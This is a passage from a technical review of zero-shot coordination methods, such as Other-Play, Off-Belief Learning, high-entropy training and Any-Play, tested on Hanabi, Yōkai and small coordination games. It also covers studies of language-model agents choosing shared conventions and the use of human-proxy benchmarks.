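Every method lost roughly a third or more of its score when agents played with partners from other training runs. With these unfamiliar partners, agents ended the game early less often, and were more often wrong when they did. Ruhdorfer and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict the colours of the cards from the agents' internal states. For every method, these classifiers were less accurate when the partner was unfamiliar, which suggests that the agents kept track of the board less well.

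In Hanabi, high-entropy training ranks first, Off-Belief Learning second and Other-Play third. Ruhdorfer and colleagues report that in Yōkai, Other-Play ranks first, high-entropy training second and Off-Belief Learning third. The evidence that Other-Play overtook Off-Belief Learning is strong. Other-Play's lead over high-entropy training is only 0.7 points, and the high-entropy score has a standard error of 0.8, so the two could be equally good. Wolski and colleagues got almost the same cross-play score for Other-Play, about 4.9, from eleven versions of the program, so that score does not depend on one team's code.

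The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of relabelling from that of randomness, because the Other-Play agents used an entropy coefficient of 0.05. With 0.01 their cross-play score was 1.1, and with 0.08 they learned nothing useful. The ordinary self-play agents also used 0.05, with $\lambda_{GAE}$ at 0.95. In Hanabi, agents trained with those two settings scored 24.31 in self-play and 24.23 in cross-play, but in Yōkai they scored 7.5 and 1.6. The high-entropy agents needed a coefficient of 0.07 and a $\lambda_{GAE}$ of 0.85 to reach 4.1 in cross-play.

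### Why the gap remains

In Yōkai, raising the entropy in training ruins play before it removes the conventions. A plan to stop early depends on several correct moves in a row, and one misplaced hint can make the game unwinnable. In the three-player game, the high-entropy agents ended every game on the first move and scored 0.9 out of a maximum of 25. About 3.6% of deals are already sorted, by a count of the possible layouts, and 3.6% of 25 is 0.9, so these agents won only by luck.

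Other-Play covers the main symmetry of Hanabi by shuffling the colours, but Yōkai also has a board that can be rotated or mirrored without changing the game. Agents that shuffled only colours scored 7.6 in self-play and 2.1 in cross-play, since they could still agree to use one particular corner for gathering the first colour they found. Rotating the board for each agent raised the cross-play score to 4.8, and adding colour shuffling brought no further gain. The list of relabellings did not include mirror images, and Ruhdorfer and colleagues consider a complete list impractical for a game this complex.

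The first level of Off-Belief Learning interprets hints as if a random player had given them. Such hints are still true in Hanabi, but a random player in Yōkai puts hints on cards regardless of their colour, so the first level has nothing to learn from them. Each imagined continuation also has to run for eight steps instead of two, because a turn in Yōkai has four parts. This used so much memory that Ruhdorfer and colleagues ran a quarter as many games in parallel. The method's self-play scores were low too, so its poor cross-play scores reflect weak play as well as incompatible conventions.

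People scored 5.7 without the memory aid, higher than any method in cross-play. This figure comes from only five people and 25 games, with a standard error of 0.5. Each pair also played a practice round and then five games, so people could get used to each other. Without the aid, Other-Play agents scored 0 with a standard recurrent network and 0.3 with one designed for longer memory.

The harder versions are a poor test of coordination because the agents barely learned to play them. With four players, no method averaged 1 point in self-play, and with 16 cards, ordinary self-play scored 0.

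### Changing the number of players

Adding players to Hanabi is a milder change because the rules stay the same, but the high-entropy agents still needed a separate training run for each number of players. The text-based agent built by Sudhakar and colleagues does not need separate runs. It takes text as input instead of the usual string of bits, whose layout depends on the number of players.

Hints to a new player also add to the list of possible moves. The agent therefore turns the situation $s$ and each legal move $a$ into separate lists of numbers, $f(s)$ and $g(a)$, and combines them to estimate the value of the move. In its basic form, the estimate is

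$$Q(s,a) = f(s)^\top g(a)$$

The network can score any number of moves this way, including moves that were not in its training. A version with text input but a fixed list of moves transferred less well, so text input alone does not explain the result.

Sudhakar and colleagues trained some agents on one team size and others on all four, then mixed them in the same games. Agents trained on one size could join teams of another, and an agent trained on all four played about as well as the specialists with the same amount of training. In the two-player game, cross-play between seeds matched self-play without deliberate relabelling. Sudhakar and colleagues think this is because situations that differ only in colour look almost identical as text.

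In cross-play with three to five players, the agents trained for a single team size scored above 15 points, well below the high-entropy agents' 21 to 24. Sudhakar and colleagues used three seeds and tested only Hanabi, so their result shows that skills can carry over to larger teams under the same rules, but not that text descriptions would help in a game like Yōkai, where a hint may be false and the players must decide when to stop.

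## Language-model agents meeting without a shared convention

The Hanabi agent by Sudhakar and colleagues reads the game as text but still had to learn it through self-play. A large language model can play a new game from a written description alone. Hayler and colleagues tested how well such models coordinate with partners without an agreed convention.

The study used two kinds of agent. At each move, a text agent gives the model the rules, its role and the history of the game, and the model chooses one action. A code agent receives the rules once and writes a Python program that can play either role. Programs take less compute to run and are easier to inspect, because a text agent's policy is never written down.

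Neither code agents nor text agents have a training run to repeat with a new seed, so each answer from the model counts as a run. For code agents, self-play pairs the two halves of one program, while cross-play pairs halves of programs written separately by the same model or different ones. For text agents, self-play pairs two copies of one model in different roles, while cross-play pairs two different models. The prompts included an explanation of cross-play and an instruction to aim for a high cross-play score.

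Nine small games each isolate one difficulty:

| Game | What the players must do |
|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Choose a safe plan when they share no code |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | Build a code during ten rounds of a similar game |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions, permuted signals | Do the same when each button triggers an unknown signal |
| Tiny Hanabi | Find the one best way to reveal a card through a move |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | Choose between two equally good codes and a safe plan |
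| Narrow Tunnel | Decide who goes first where only one fits |
| Brittle Bridge | Cross in turn, because the bridge collapses if both stay on it |
| Matrix Game | Pick the same cell from many that pay equally |
| Permuted Levers | Match levers that are numbered differently for each player |

Two text agents, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, were paired only with copies of themselves in all nine games to limit costs. They still often failed badly, for example by scoring 0 or less in Cat and Dog. In seven of the nine games, GPT-5.2 failed 9% to 22% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast failed 4% to 53% of the time.

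### Opposite codes that both seem natural

In Cat and Dog, an agreed light code earns 10 points and removing the barrier earns a safe 5. Pairs of different text agents averaged well below 5. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote in its reasoning that neither code was inherently better, but still chose "light on" for the cat as the usual choice. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the opposite code to be the natural one and guessed dog. It did not consider stopping for half a point.

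Gemini 3 Pro always used the same code, so it coordinated well with itself. Other models had no usable code. When Hayler and colleagues prompted each model 100 times from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned the light on regardless of which animal Alice saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy. As Alice they removed the barrier, and as Bob they stopped if they could see only the light. Qwen3-Max-Thinking did much worse than Qwen3-14B despite having about a trillion parameters.

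If each model has its own idea of the natural code, two copies should be able to use it and earn 10. Hayler and colleagues therefore told the agents that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 then removed the barrier only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and instead turned the light on for both animals. When Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think saw a dog, the rate at which they removed the barrier fell from more than 95% to about half. The instruction made the models rely on a shared code but did not give them a consistent one.

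Rewording the game without changing the payoffs also changed how the models played. When the signals were described as "red light" and "blue light" instead of on and off, the GPT models removed the barrier more often, while Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think removed it less often. Qwen3-14B also more often ended the game for 1 point, and this became even more frequent when the whole description was in German.

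More reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 mini averaged 3.23 points with a copy of itself at low reasoning effort but only 0.86 at high effort, because longer reasoning made it more likely to assume a shared code. Hayler and colleagues report the same pattern for Grok 4.1 Fast, but its scores of 1.20, −0.75 and 0.41 at low, medium and high effort each have a standard error of about 1, so they show no clear trend. Three later models removed the barrier more often at high effort than at low:

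| Barrier removed as Alice | Low effort | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than GPT-5.2 but chose the safe action far less often, whereas Gemini 3.1 Pro chose it more often than its predecessor. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5 as Alice in all five games with each of four partners, as it would if it always removed the barrier.

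### How names help and mislead

Programs written by code agents averaged 9.75 in Cat and Dog when both halves came from the same program. The average fell to 2.41 when the halves came from separate programs by the same model, and to −0.51 when they came from programs by different models. Gemini 3 Pro's programs all used the same code and scored 10 with each other, while Claude Opus 4.5's often used opposite codes and averaged −7.50. These figures come from only six programs per model.

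Many of the codes came from ordering the names. Some programs listed "cat" before "dog" and "on" before "off", and so matched the cat with the light on. Others treated off as 0 and on as 1, which matched the cat with the light off. Even alphabetical order depends on the language, since the German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The names of cards and actions can also help agents choose the same code. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, two equally good codes earn 10 and a safe plan earns 8. Different models independently matched action A with card 1 and action C with card 2, and their programs averaged 9.53 when they played together. A method that ignores names could earn only the safe plan's 8.

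In the original Tiny Hanabi, only one code always earns 10, and it uses A for card 2. Claude Opus 4.5 instead wrote a program that matched letters to cards in alphabetical order, with A for card 1 and B for card 2, which earns 9 on average. Programs from different models averaged only 6.48 when paired, although the payoffs alone are enough to identify a single best policy.

Hayler and colleagues tested this conflict with a set of levers. One paid 1.01, slightly more than the others, and another had a big red arrow next to it. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the higher payoff, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Two agents would coordinate under either rule if both followed it.

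Text agents did well in Hint-Guess, a game in which one player knows which card in the partner's hand is the target and shows a card from its own hand as a hint. The best hint may be an exact match, a similar card, or a card that makes sense only because a different target would have called for a different hint. Four models mostly gave the hints a person would give and matched the human average of 0.75. They won all their games in three types of situation and 92% in the hardest. In one failure, the hinter showed an exact match, but the guesser sorted both hands alphabetically and picked a different card by its position. Code agents relied on such sorting rules much more and did poorly.

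Code agents also solved a game that standard reinforcement-learning methods usually fail to. In the game, Bob can pull a lever that releases either a tiger or a trampoline, and only Alice knows which. If Alice jumps, Bob can infer that it is a trampoline and pull the lever. Reinforcement learning tends to settle on Alice never jumping and Bob never pulling, because neither player gains by changing alone. A language model can reason about changing both players' behaviour together.

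### Coordination-friendly definitions

In the original task, designers agree on a learning rule before they know the game. For language models, Hayler and colleagues propose that designers instead all add the same short text of general principles, called a coordination-friendly definition, to their agents' prompts. For the corridor robots of the first section, it might read: "Do not count on a side, a signal or an order of turns that your partner could just as well have reversed. Choose a plan that works either way." Robots following this text would slow down.

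Their hand-written version rules out any plan that relies on a replaceable signalling code or on roles that two similar players could swap. It leaves the model to classify conventions as arbitrary or essential.

The table shows each result first without the definition, then with it. The text agents played with copies of themselves. The last column gives average scores when programs from different models played together.

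| Game | Grok 4.1 Fast, failures | GPT-5.2, failures | Programs, cross-play score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | 53% → 0% | 9% → 0% | −0.5 → 4.5 |
| Ad-Hoc Conventions | 4% → 0% | 16% → 0% | 25.5 → 36.2 |
| Same, permuted signals | 8% → 4% | 14% → 2% | 51.2 → 43.7 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 23% → 5% | 10% → 18% | 6.5 → 6.6 |
| Tiny Hanabi Fixed | 21% → 3% | 20% → 13% | 9.5 → 7.1 |
| Narrow Tunnel | 0% → 0% | 2% → 2% | −21.8 → −16.0 |
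| Brittle Bridge | 14% → 30% | 10% → 10% | −146.9 → −93.4 |
| Matrix Game | 34% → 3% | 22% → 16% | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Permuted Levers | 2% → 2% | 2% → 2% | 5.5 → 5.9 |

Failures became rarer in six games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2, but the two versions of Ad-Hoc Conventions make the improvement look larger than it was. In that game, players can learn a code in the early rounds and use it afterwards. In the simpler version, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7 without the definition. With it, both scored exactly 50, because they revealed the answer in every round and never formed a code. Hayler and colleagues call this under-coordination and note that Off-Belief Learning would have the same problem.

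In Brittle Bridge, the failure rate makes the definition look worse than it is. Grok 4.1 Fast failed twice as often with the definition, but its average score rose from about −150 to −16 because the bridge no longer collapsed, which had carried a 1,000-point penalty. Instead, the agents sometimes failed because each waited for the other to go first.

The definition clearly helped programs in Cat and Dog. It also led them to choose the 1.01 lever consistently over the one with the arrow. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, it made the programs less likely to use the alphabetical code that had worked, and the average fell below 8, the safe payoff.

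Showing the models examples instead of principles was less reliable. Hayler and colleagues added sample rounds of good play from three other games to the prompt and tested four models in Cat and Dog, with five games per pairing. The published scores for different partners average 2.9 without help and 4.8 with examples. The examples seem to have helped, but five games is too few to be sure, and some pairings still lost points. With the definition, every pairing scored 5 in every game.

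### Finding the text automatically

A program can also search for a good definition. Hayler and colleagues used Cat and Dog and Brittle Bridge for the search:

1. A model proposes five short definitions.
2. Grok 4.1 Fast writes programs for both games without seeing any definition. A second model call, the critic, revises each program up to four times to make it follow the definition under test.
3. The revised programs play each other, and their average cross-play score becomes the definition's score.
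4. GPT-5.4 adds, removes or rewords a principle in one of the best definitions. If the new version beats the old one in a quick test on one game, it goes on to a full test on both.
5. After 20 rounds of changes, the program keeps the definition with the best balance of scores across the two games.

The critic evaluates each half of a program separately because the two halves will have different partners in cross-play. The winning definition is a single sentence, about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written text. It instructs the agent to prefer actions that make sense under several interpretations a partner might have, and to avoid actions that depend on the partner guessing one unstated reason.

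The search used only programs, but the sentence it found also helped Grok 4.1 Fast as a text agent, more than the hand-written version did. Programs from different models improved modestly. Separate programs from the same model did not improve when the test covered other models. The search used only two games, so the sentence may not cover difficulties that arise in others.

### Hanabi

Neither definition helped text agents in a small version of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and one life. They scored well below the 7.7 out of 9 that high-entropy training reaches. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a playable red 1, but the hint also marked a yellow 1 that was useless because the team had already played one. GPT-5.2 assumed that a partner would only mark cards worth playing, and it played the older of the two, the yellow 1. The team lost its only life and scored zero.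 Many human players follow the convention of marking only playable cards, but Gemini 3 Pro did not.

Results from the full game are more favourable. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in teams of two to five, without retraining for each team size. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points out of 25 when a program tracked what each player could deduce from the hints. When the models had to keep their own notes, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 and o4-mini 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini player and one to four o4-mini players scored between those two averages.

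The mixed teams did well compared with agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, which lost most of their score in cross-play. But this evidence covers one pair of models, and all players had the same detailed instructions. The mixed teams may also have done well because models that score at this level don't use elaborate conventions, so they have less to lose with an unfamiliar partner. Teams kept their points when they lost a game, which makes the scores hard to compare with those under the published rules.

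### Agreeing on the obvious answer

Language models do best when shared names point to one answer. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 models and 301 people to name a city, a colour, a number and other such things. Some only had to give a valid answer, while others earned a reward for matching a partner or for differing from one. The table shows how often two answers agreed:

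| Task | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Different models matched each other more often than people did, partly because their usual answers were similar and partly because they changed their answers in order to match. When asked for any positive number, models named 1 in about 6% of answers, but they named it in 79% when they had to match. Models did worse than people when the answers had to differ.

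Telling the models that they faced a copy had little effect on average, unlike in Cat and Dog. This may be because a model naming a number has no safe alternative to guessing what its partner will say, whereas in Cat and Dog, believing that its partner thinks alike can lead a model to abandon the safe plan.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favoured options in the middle and missed cultural cues. More reasoning did not help. One model often wrote a long justification and then picked the first option on a randomly shuffled list.

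A short prompt to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans brought the models up to the human level or above. Designers could share this prompt as easily as a coordination-friendly definition, which is also brief, but the prompt encourages agents to use cultural associations, while the definition discourages arbitrary conventions. The cultural prompt suits partners who see the same names and know the same culture. It doesn't help partners who see different names, as the two players in Permuted Levers do.

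Language-model agents can fail to coordinate even when they can talk to each other. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) had 32 models solve mazes in pairs. Each agent saw about half the cells, and the two could talk freely but had to agree on every move. Most models did worse with a copy of themselves than alone with both halves of the map. In one failure, an agent gave coordinates as row and column, and its partner read them as column and row.

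The score also depended on which model sent the first message. On a scale where 1 is a complete solution, o3 and gpt-4.1-mini scored 0.77 when o3 went first and 0.62 when gpt-4.1-mini did. The stronger model usually began by defining a coordinate system and the starting point. When a weaker model took over after that one message, the pair still did much better than two weaker models on their own. A zero-shot agent cannot send such a message unless the game provides a channel for it.

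### What a shared text can replace

A designer using a language model needs an accurate description of the game in words, but not a training run for each game, a list of symmetries or a resettable simulator. Partners must then share the wording of that description or learn to ignore differences in it. Defining a term helps with this only if the models apply the definition in the same way.

Hayler and colleagues assume that all designers adopt the same text. In Cat and Dog, the payoffs suggest that it would sometimes be enough for one player to follow it. If only Alice follows it, she removes the barrier and earns 5 with any sensible Bob. If only Bob follows it and Alice uses the light, he stops and the pair earns 0.5. In Brittle Bridge, however, following the text can leave both players waiting, and only a rule about who goes first would resolve that.

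Designers could add such a rule, or tell every agent to match options alphabetically. That would bring back the loophole that Treutlein and colleagues found, an arbitrary tie-break agreed in advance. It would also fail if one agent had an English description and the other a German one, the kind of difference the original task was meant to allow for.

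## What each method must be given, and when that decides its use

A shared text is easy to agree on, but most of the other methods need something an agreement can't supply. The table lists these needs for the main methods. The fourth column includes only coordination tests, so it leaves out Ridge Rider's image classifiers.

| Method | Must be given | Must compute | Largest test | Without the requirement |
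|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | The game's symmetries | One self-play run | Hanabi, Yōkai | Same as self-play |
| Symmetry-breaking augmentation | Symmetries and trained partners | One best response | Hanabi | Agent learns only the pool's own conventions |
| Equivariant networks | A group of symmetries | One network pass per relabelling at every move | Hanabi | Nothing to average over |
| Learned relabellings | A training environment | Six self-play policies and 144 billion steps of search | Hanabi, OvercookedV2 | Weak starting policies spoil the search |
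| MATE | Symmetries and the partner's attention maps | One training run with an object detector | OvercookedV2 | Chance level in the card game |
| K-level reasoning | A random player that sometimes earns a reward | Six agents, about 288 GPU-hours | Two-player Hanabi | Level 1 learns nothing |
| Off-Belief Learning | A simulator with resets to any state | A belief model and an agent for each level | Three-player Hanabi, Yōkai | Slower training, so far only for small games |
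| Separate task and partner modules | Practice games with each new partner | Some retraining per partner | One-colour Hanabi | Agent guesses between equally good options |
| Ridge Rider | Precise second derivatives | Eigenvectors at every step, over many searches | Ten levers | Ridges may change order between runs |
| Lifelong training | Trained partners | Up to 200 million steps per partner | Hanabi | No training |
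| Fictitious Co-Play | A training environment | A pool of partners, at least 96 GPU-days for 32 | Hanabi | A uniform pool leaves gaps |
| Cross-Environment Cooperation | A generator of solvable tasks | One long run for all tasks | Overcooked | Habits tied to one layout |
| High-entropy training | A good entropy setting | Over 40 GPU-hours per run | Five-player Hanabi, Yōkai | A search of over 1,600 GPU-hours |
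| Language models with a shared text | A description of the game in words | Model calls, but no training | Three-colour Hanabi | Agents may choose opposite codes |

Hanabi is the largest test for most methods. Muglich and colleagues describe its state space as one of the largest among Dec-POMDP benchmarks, but it is a card game with short, exact rules that every designer can look up.

### Access limits and computing limits

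Some methods have access limits, meaning they need things that more computing can't produce, such as a rulebook for traffic or a copy of a competitor's car. Other-Play needs a list of symmetries, Off-Belief Learning needs a resettable simulator, and MATE needs agents to exchange attention maps.

Computing limits are different because cheaper hardware may ease them. Each extra player in Hanabi added about 20 hours to a high-entropy run by Forkel and colleagues, an increase a firm can plan for. Other computing needs, such as those of equivariant networks with many colours and of Ridge Rider's exact method, grow too fast for cheaper hardware to help much.

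Designers can sometimes compute what a method needs when they don't have it, though the result is seldom as good. A search for relabellings can replace a list of symmetries, but Forkel and colleagues point out that it may miss some. Fictitious Co-Play trains its own partners, but they all come from the designer's program, which may never produce the conventions that a competitor's agents use.

Published comparisons differ in which requirements they count. Cui and colleagues mark only symmetries and simulator access as limitations. Nekoei and colleagues also count joint training of both players, the true identities of an agent's cards and a view of the partner's intended move, which raises the number of requirements for the strongest version of Other-Play from one to four. Three of the four are easy for a designer to meet, because a program that runs both players already has this information.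 The symmetries are harder because they don't come with the simulator.

### Why published scores do not form a ranking

Other-Play on top of the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) scores 15.32 in cross-play in one paper and 10.10 in another. The table shows how far the two papers differ for all four versions of SAD:

| Cross-play in Hanabi | SAD | With Other-Play | With auxiliary task | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
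| Hu and colleagues | 2.52 | 15.32 | 17.65 | 22.07 |
| Nekoei and colleagues | 7.70 | 10.10 | 20.97 | 21.23 |

Other-Play alone adds almost 13 points in the first row and 2.4 in the second. The networks differed, since Nekoei and colleagues also varied the type and size of the memory. Their figure is for one selected agent paired with the other nine, while the first row averages over all pairs.

The difference comes from the agents and how each paper chose them, since the games are repeatable. Lucas and Allen (*Any-Play*, 2022) replayed the 12 Other-Play models from the first row and got 15.3 again. For plain SAD, they added 13 models from an earlier project, and the average rose from 2.52 to 4.5.

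Scores vary even more when the learning algorithm changes. Other-Play scored 8.61 with independent PPO and 21.77 in the comparison by Cui and colleagues. A cross-play score therefore depends on the learning algorithm, the network and the choice of seeds as well as the method, and only comparisons within one study hold these fixed.

Small differences between the top scores need careful interpretation. High-entropy training beat the previous best two-player score by only 0.15 points. Forkel and colleagues describe a statistically correct way to estimate the error of a cross-play average, but for this comparison they used the usual estimate to match earlier papers and save computation.

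### Partners from other methods

Most of the methods assume that the partner's designer followed the same rule. Lucas and Allen tested what happens when this assumption fails and proposed a training method, Any-Play, for that case.

In Any-Play, one agent receives a random number $z$ from 1 to $N$ before each training game. Its partner has to work out the number from the way the agent plays, and both earn a bonus if the partner's guess is good:

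$$R = R_{\text{game}} + \lambda \log q(z \mid o)$$

Here $q(z \mid o)$ is the probability that the partner's network assigns to the correct number after observations $o$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the bonus. The first agent learns up to $N$ recognizable styles of play, all of which still have to score well. The second agent learns to recognize and adapt to them, and only the second agent plays in the tests.

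The method does not need to be given the game's symmetries or a pool of partners, but its results depend on the number of styles. In the Cat and Dog game, ten separately trained pairs all cooperated perfectly with four styles, which is also the number of actions Alice can choose from. She used her one action to reveal her style and could not also signal the pet, so Bob learned to guess only when he could see the pet. With two, three, five or six styles, some pairs formed clashing codes. In Hanabi the number mattered less, and anything from 8 to 64 styles gave good results.

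Lucas and Allen then paired 128 Hanabi agents from nine methods in every combination, for almost 41 million games. The table's last column covers only partners from three methods not designed for zero-shot coordination: independent Q-learning, value decomposition networks and plain SAD.

| Method | Same method | Other methods | Partners not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD with Other-Play | 15.3 | 12.2 | 5.8 |
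| SAD with auxiliary task | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| SAD with both | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| SAD with Any-Play | 13.5 | 10.3 | 6.4 |
| SAD with auxiliary task and Any-Play | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Off-Belief Learning fell from first place to last. Its agents all arrive at the same policy, and their training doesn't prepare them for a partner with a different one. Other-Play helped plain SAD, which scored only 7.3 with partners trained by other methods. But for agents that already had the auxiliary task, adding Other-Play raised scores by 4.4 points with partners trained by the same method, with no improvement when partners came from other methods.

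Any-Play's lead is modest, and the pool affects it. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 74 used SAD and only five used Off-Belief Learning, so the SAD-based agents were paired with many others that also used SAD. Lucas and Allen warn that a pool can favour one kind of method, which is why they added the last column. They also argue that SAD was a handicap for their own agents, because plain SAD did worse than the two simpler methods.

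Scores in the last column are bound to be low, because no agent can do well with a dozen contradictory private codes unless it can tell them apart during the game. For this reason, Cui and colleagues tested only with partners that a stranger could reasonably be expected to understand, and Off-Belief Learning did far better with those. The method is a good choice when partners' hints mean roughly what they show, but not when partners use private codes.

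### Designers with different copies of the game

All the methods in that test also assumed that every designer knows the same game. The noisy version of the task, by Anwar and colleagues, drops this assumption. The true game $E$ comes from a known range of games, and each designer sees a distorted copy of it, $E_1$ or $E_2$. Training then looks for policies that do well in the true game although each player knows only its own copy:

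$$\max_{\pi^1,\,\pi^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{E,\,E_1,\,E_2}\ J\big(\pi^1(\cdot \mid E_1),\ \pi^2(\cdot \mid E_2);\ E\big)$$

Formally, this is an ordinary Dec-POMDP whose hidden state includes which game is the true one, so existing methods apply unchanged. Anwar and colleagues used Other-Play for lever games and a partner-pool method for two grid worlds.

Their simplest game has three levers with random payoffs averaging 5, and the players lose 2 points if they pull different ones. Suppose the levers pay 6, 5 and 4, but one player's copy of the payoffs shows 5.5, 5.8 and 4. That player pulls the second lever, a partner with an accurate copy pulls the first, and they lose 2 points. In a 16-round version, each player sees what the other pulled and can correct such mistakes.

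Agents trained with one fixed level of noise cooperated well when both players' copies had that level. When the levels differed, they did only as well as if both had the noisier copy. Training over many noise levels fixed this in the longer game, where a player with a very noisy copy learned to follow one with an accurate copy. It made little difference in the one-round game because the players had no chance to learn from each other.

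Every designer still has to know the range of possible games and roughly how distorted each agent's copy of the game may be. Mild errors in this knowledge did little harm in the lever game. But when only one of the two agents had trained over many noise levels, the pair did hardly better than if neither had, so a designer gains little by adopting the method alone. The largest group that learned to coordinate had five agents. Anwar and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, and all the games were much smaller than Hanabi.

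### Whether cross-play predicts success with people

Researchers often use cross-play as a cheaper substitute for tests with people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) introduces a more direct test for Hanabi, using programs that imitate human players.

They started from 101,096 two-player games on the website hanab.live and trained networks to predict each player's next move. These imitators broke down in unfamiliar positions and lost all three lives in 11% to 18% of two-player games, and in most three-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained them further by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitator:

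$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_{\text{imitator}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

The first term is the usual training loss, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the new policy $\pi$ has moved from the imitator's choices. The resulting proxies almost never lost a game with a copy of themselves, and still predicted 63% of human moves in games outside their training data.

To stop researchers from tuning agents to the proxies, Dizdarević and colleagues keep them on a server and allow each entrant 1,000 games. Lost games score zero. In the two-player game, the first results were:

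| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to an imitator of all 101,096 games | 22.59 | 23 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to an imitator of 1,858 games | 19.41 | 20 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Self-play with independent PPO | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, a language model | 5.43 | 0 |

Off-Belief Learning, Other-Play and self-play rank in the same order in the proxy test as in cross-play, which gives some support to using cross-play as a guide. The sizes of the gaps between them do not give the same support. Other-Play's median is five points above its mean, which suggests that its agent usually played well with the proxies but sometimes lost the game outright. The high-entropy agents that lead in cross-play were not tested with the proxies, though their result would be the most informative.

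Fictitious Co-Play did much worse than its record in Overcooked suggests. Its pool had 36 training runs with four snapshots each, so Dizdarević and colleagues could train only one agent with it. The agent also had no memory beyond the current observation, so the score may reflect the network as much as the method.

Access to human games affected the score more than the choice among the best general methods. With 1,858 recorded games, training against an imitator scored lower than Off-Belief Learning, which uses no human games. With the full collection, it came within 0.2 points of what the proxies score with each other. The comparison favors this approach because the proxies learned from the same collection. Still, a firm with enough records of its future partners may not need a zero-shot method.

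The proxies also represent only one community of players, because all the recorded games follow the H-group conventions, a set of strategies that players on the site learn and combine. Off-Belief Learning scored only about 16 with Clone Bot, which imitates players from a different website. Nobody has yet checked the proxies against people in live games, a test that Dizdarević and colleagues leave to future work.

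The limited evidence from live games is mixed. In a test by Hu and colleagues, people did better with an Other-Play agent than with a self-play agent. But Lucas and Allen describe a study by Siu and colleagues in which people reacted strongly against an agent with a top cross-play score and preferred one not optimized for cross-play. Cross-play doesn't directly measure how much people like a partner or how well they score with it, and the two can differ.

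### Cars and software agents from different firms

Access limits hardly matter in a card game, where anyone can identify the symmetries, reset the simulator and download trained partners. They become decisive in the settings that motivated the research, some of which already exist. Hayler and colleagues point to programming tools such as Cursor, where agents from different AI providers work on the same code. They also cite Waymo's cars already on the road, which have had trouble deciding which of them goes first.

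Suppose two driverless cars from different firms meet where a burst pipe has closed half the street. Swapping the cars would not be a symmetry, because one is facing uphill and the other has a queue behind it. Neither firm can list the symmetries of such a scene in advance, so Other-Play is of little use. Neither has the other's driving policy to train with, and a sample from last year would be out of date after the next software update. Each firm can reset its own simulator, as Off-Belief Learning requires, but that simulator relies on the firm's own guess at how streets and other cars behave.

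Methods without these access limits have other problems here. The first level of k-level reasoning trains with a car that moves at random and seldom gets through a narrow gap, so it might learn only to keep away from that car. High-entropy training could fail as it does in Yōkai, because one random mistake can block the gap. These are predictions based on small games, since nobody has tested the methods on such a case.

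Software agents often can't reset their environment. An agent that edits a live database or uses a website, for example, can't return it to an earlier state and try again. Language models avoid this problem because they need only a description of the task.

### A protocol instead of a learning rule

If competing firms can agree on a learning rule, they could presumably agree on a protocol instead. A rule such as "keep right" solves the corridor problem completely, requires no computation and is easy for a regulator to check. A learning rule may even be harder to agree on because, as Anwar and colleagues note, firms that may not know of one another would also need matching simulators.

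Hanabi players have written a protocol, the H-group conventions, that requires no training runs. People using it averaged 23.37 points in the 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. That average is probably somewhat high, since no game in the sample scored below 13 and lost games seem to be missing, but it is still close to the best cross-play scores of trained agents.

The usual objection to a protocol is that it covers only what its designers foresaw, while the task Hu and colleagues defined involves games that nobody knows yet. For example, "keep right" doesn't help when a burst pipe leaves only one side open. An agent must also be able to apply the protocol. When DeepSeek-R1 was given a description of the H-group conventions, its two-player score rose from 5.43 to 9.91, but its median score over 100 games stayed at zero.

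Most of the methods don't cover unforeseen situations either, which weakens this reply. Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning and high-entropy training each need the game before training starts, and then take hours or days to train. Two cars that meet at a blocked street have only seconds to coordinate. A learning rule helps there only if the agents trained over a wide range of situations, as in Cross-Environment Cooperation or the noisy lever games, or if they can reason from a description on the spot, as language models do. None of these has been shown to work in traffic.

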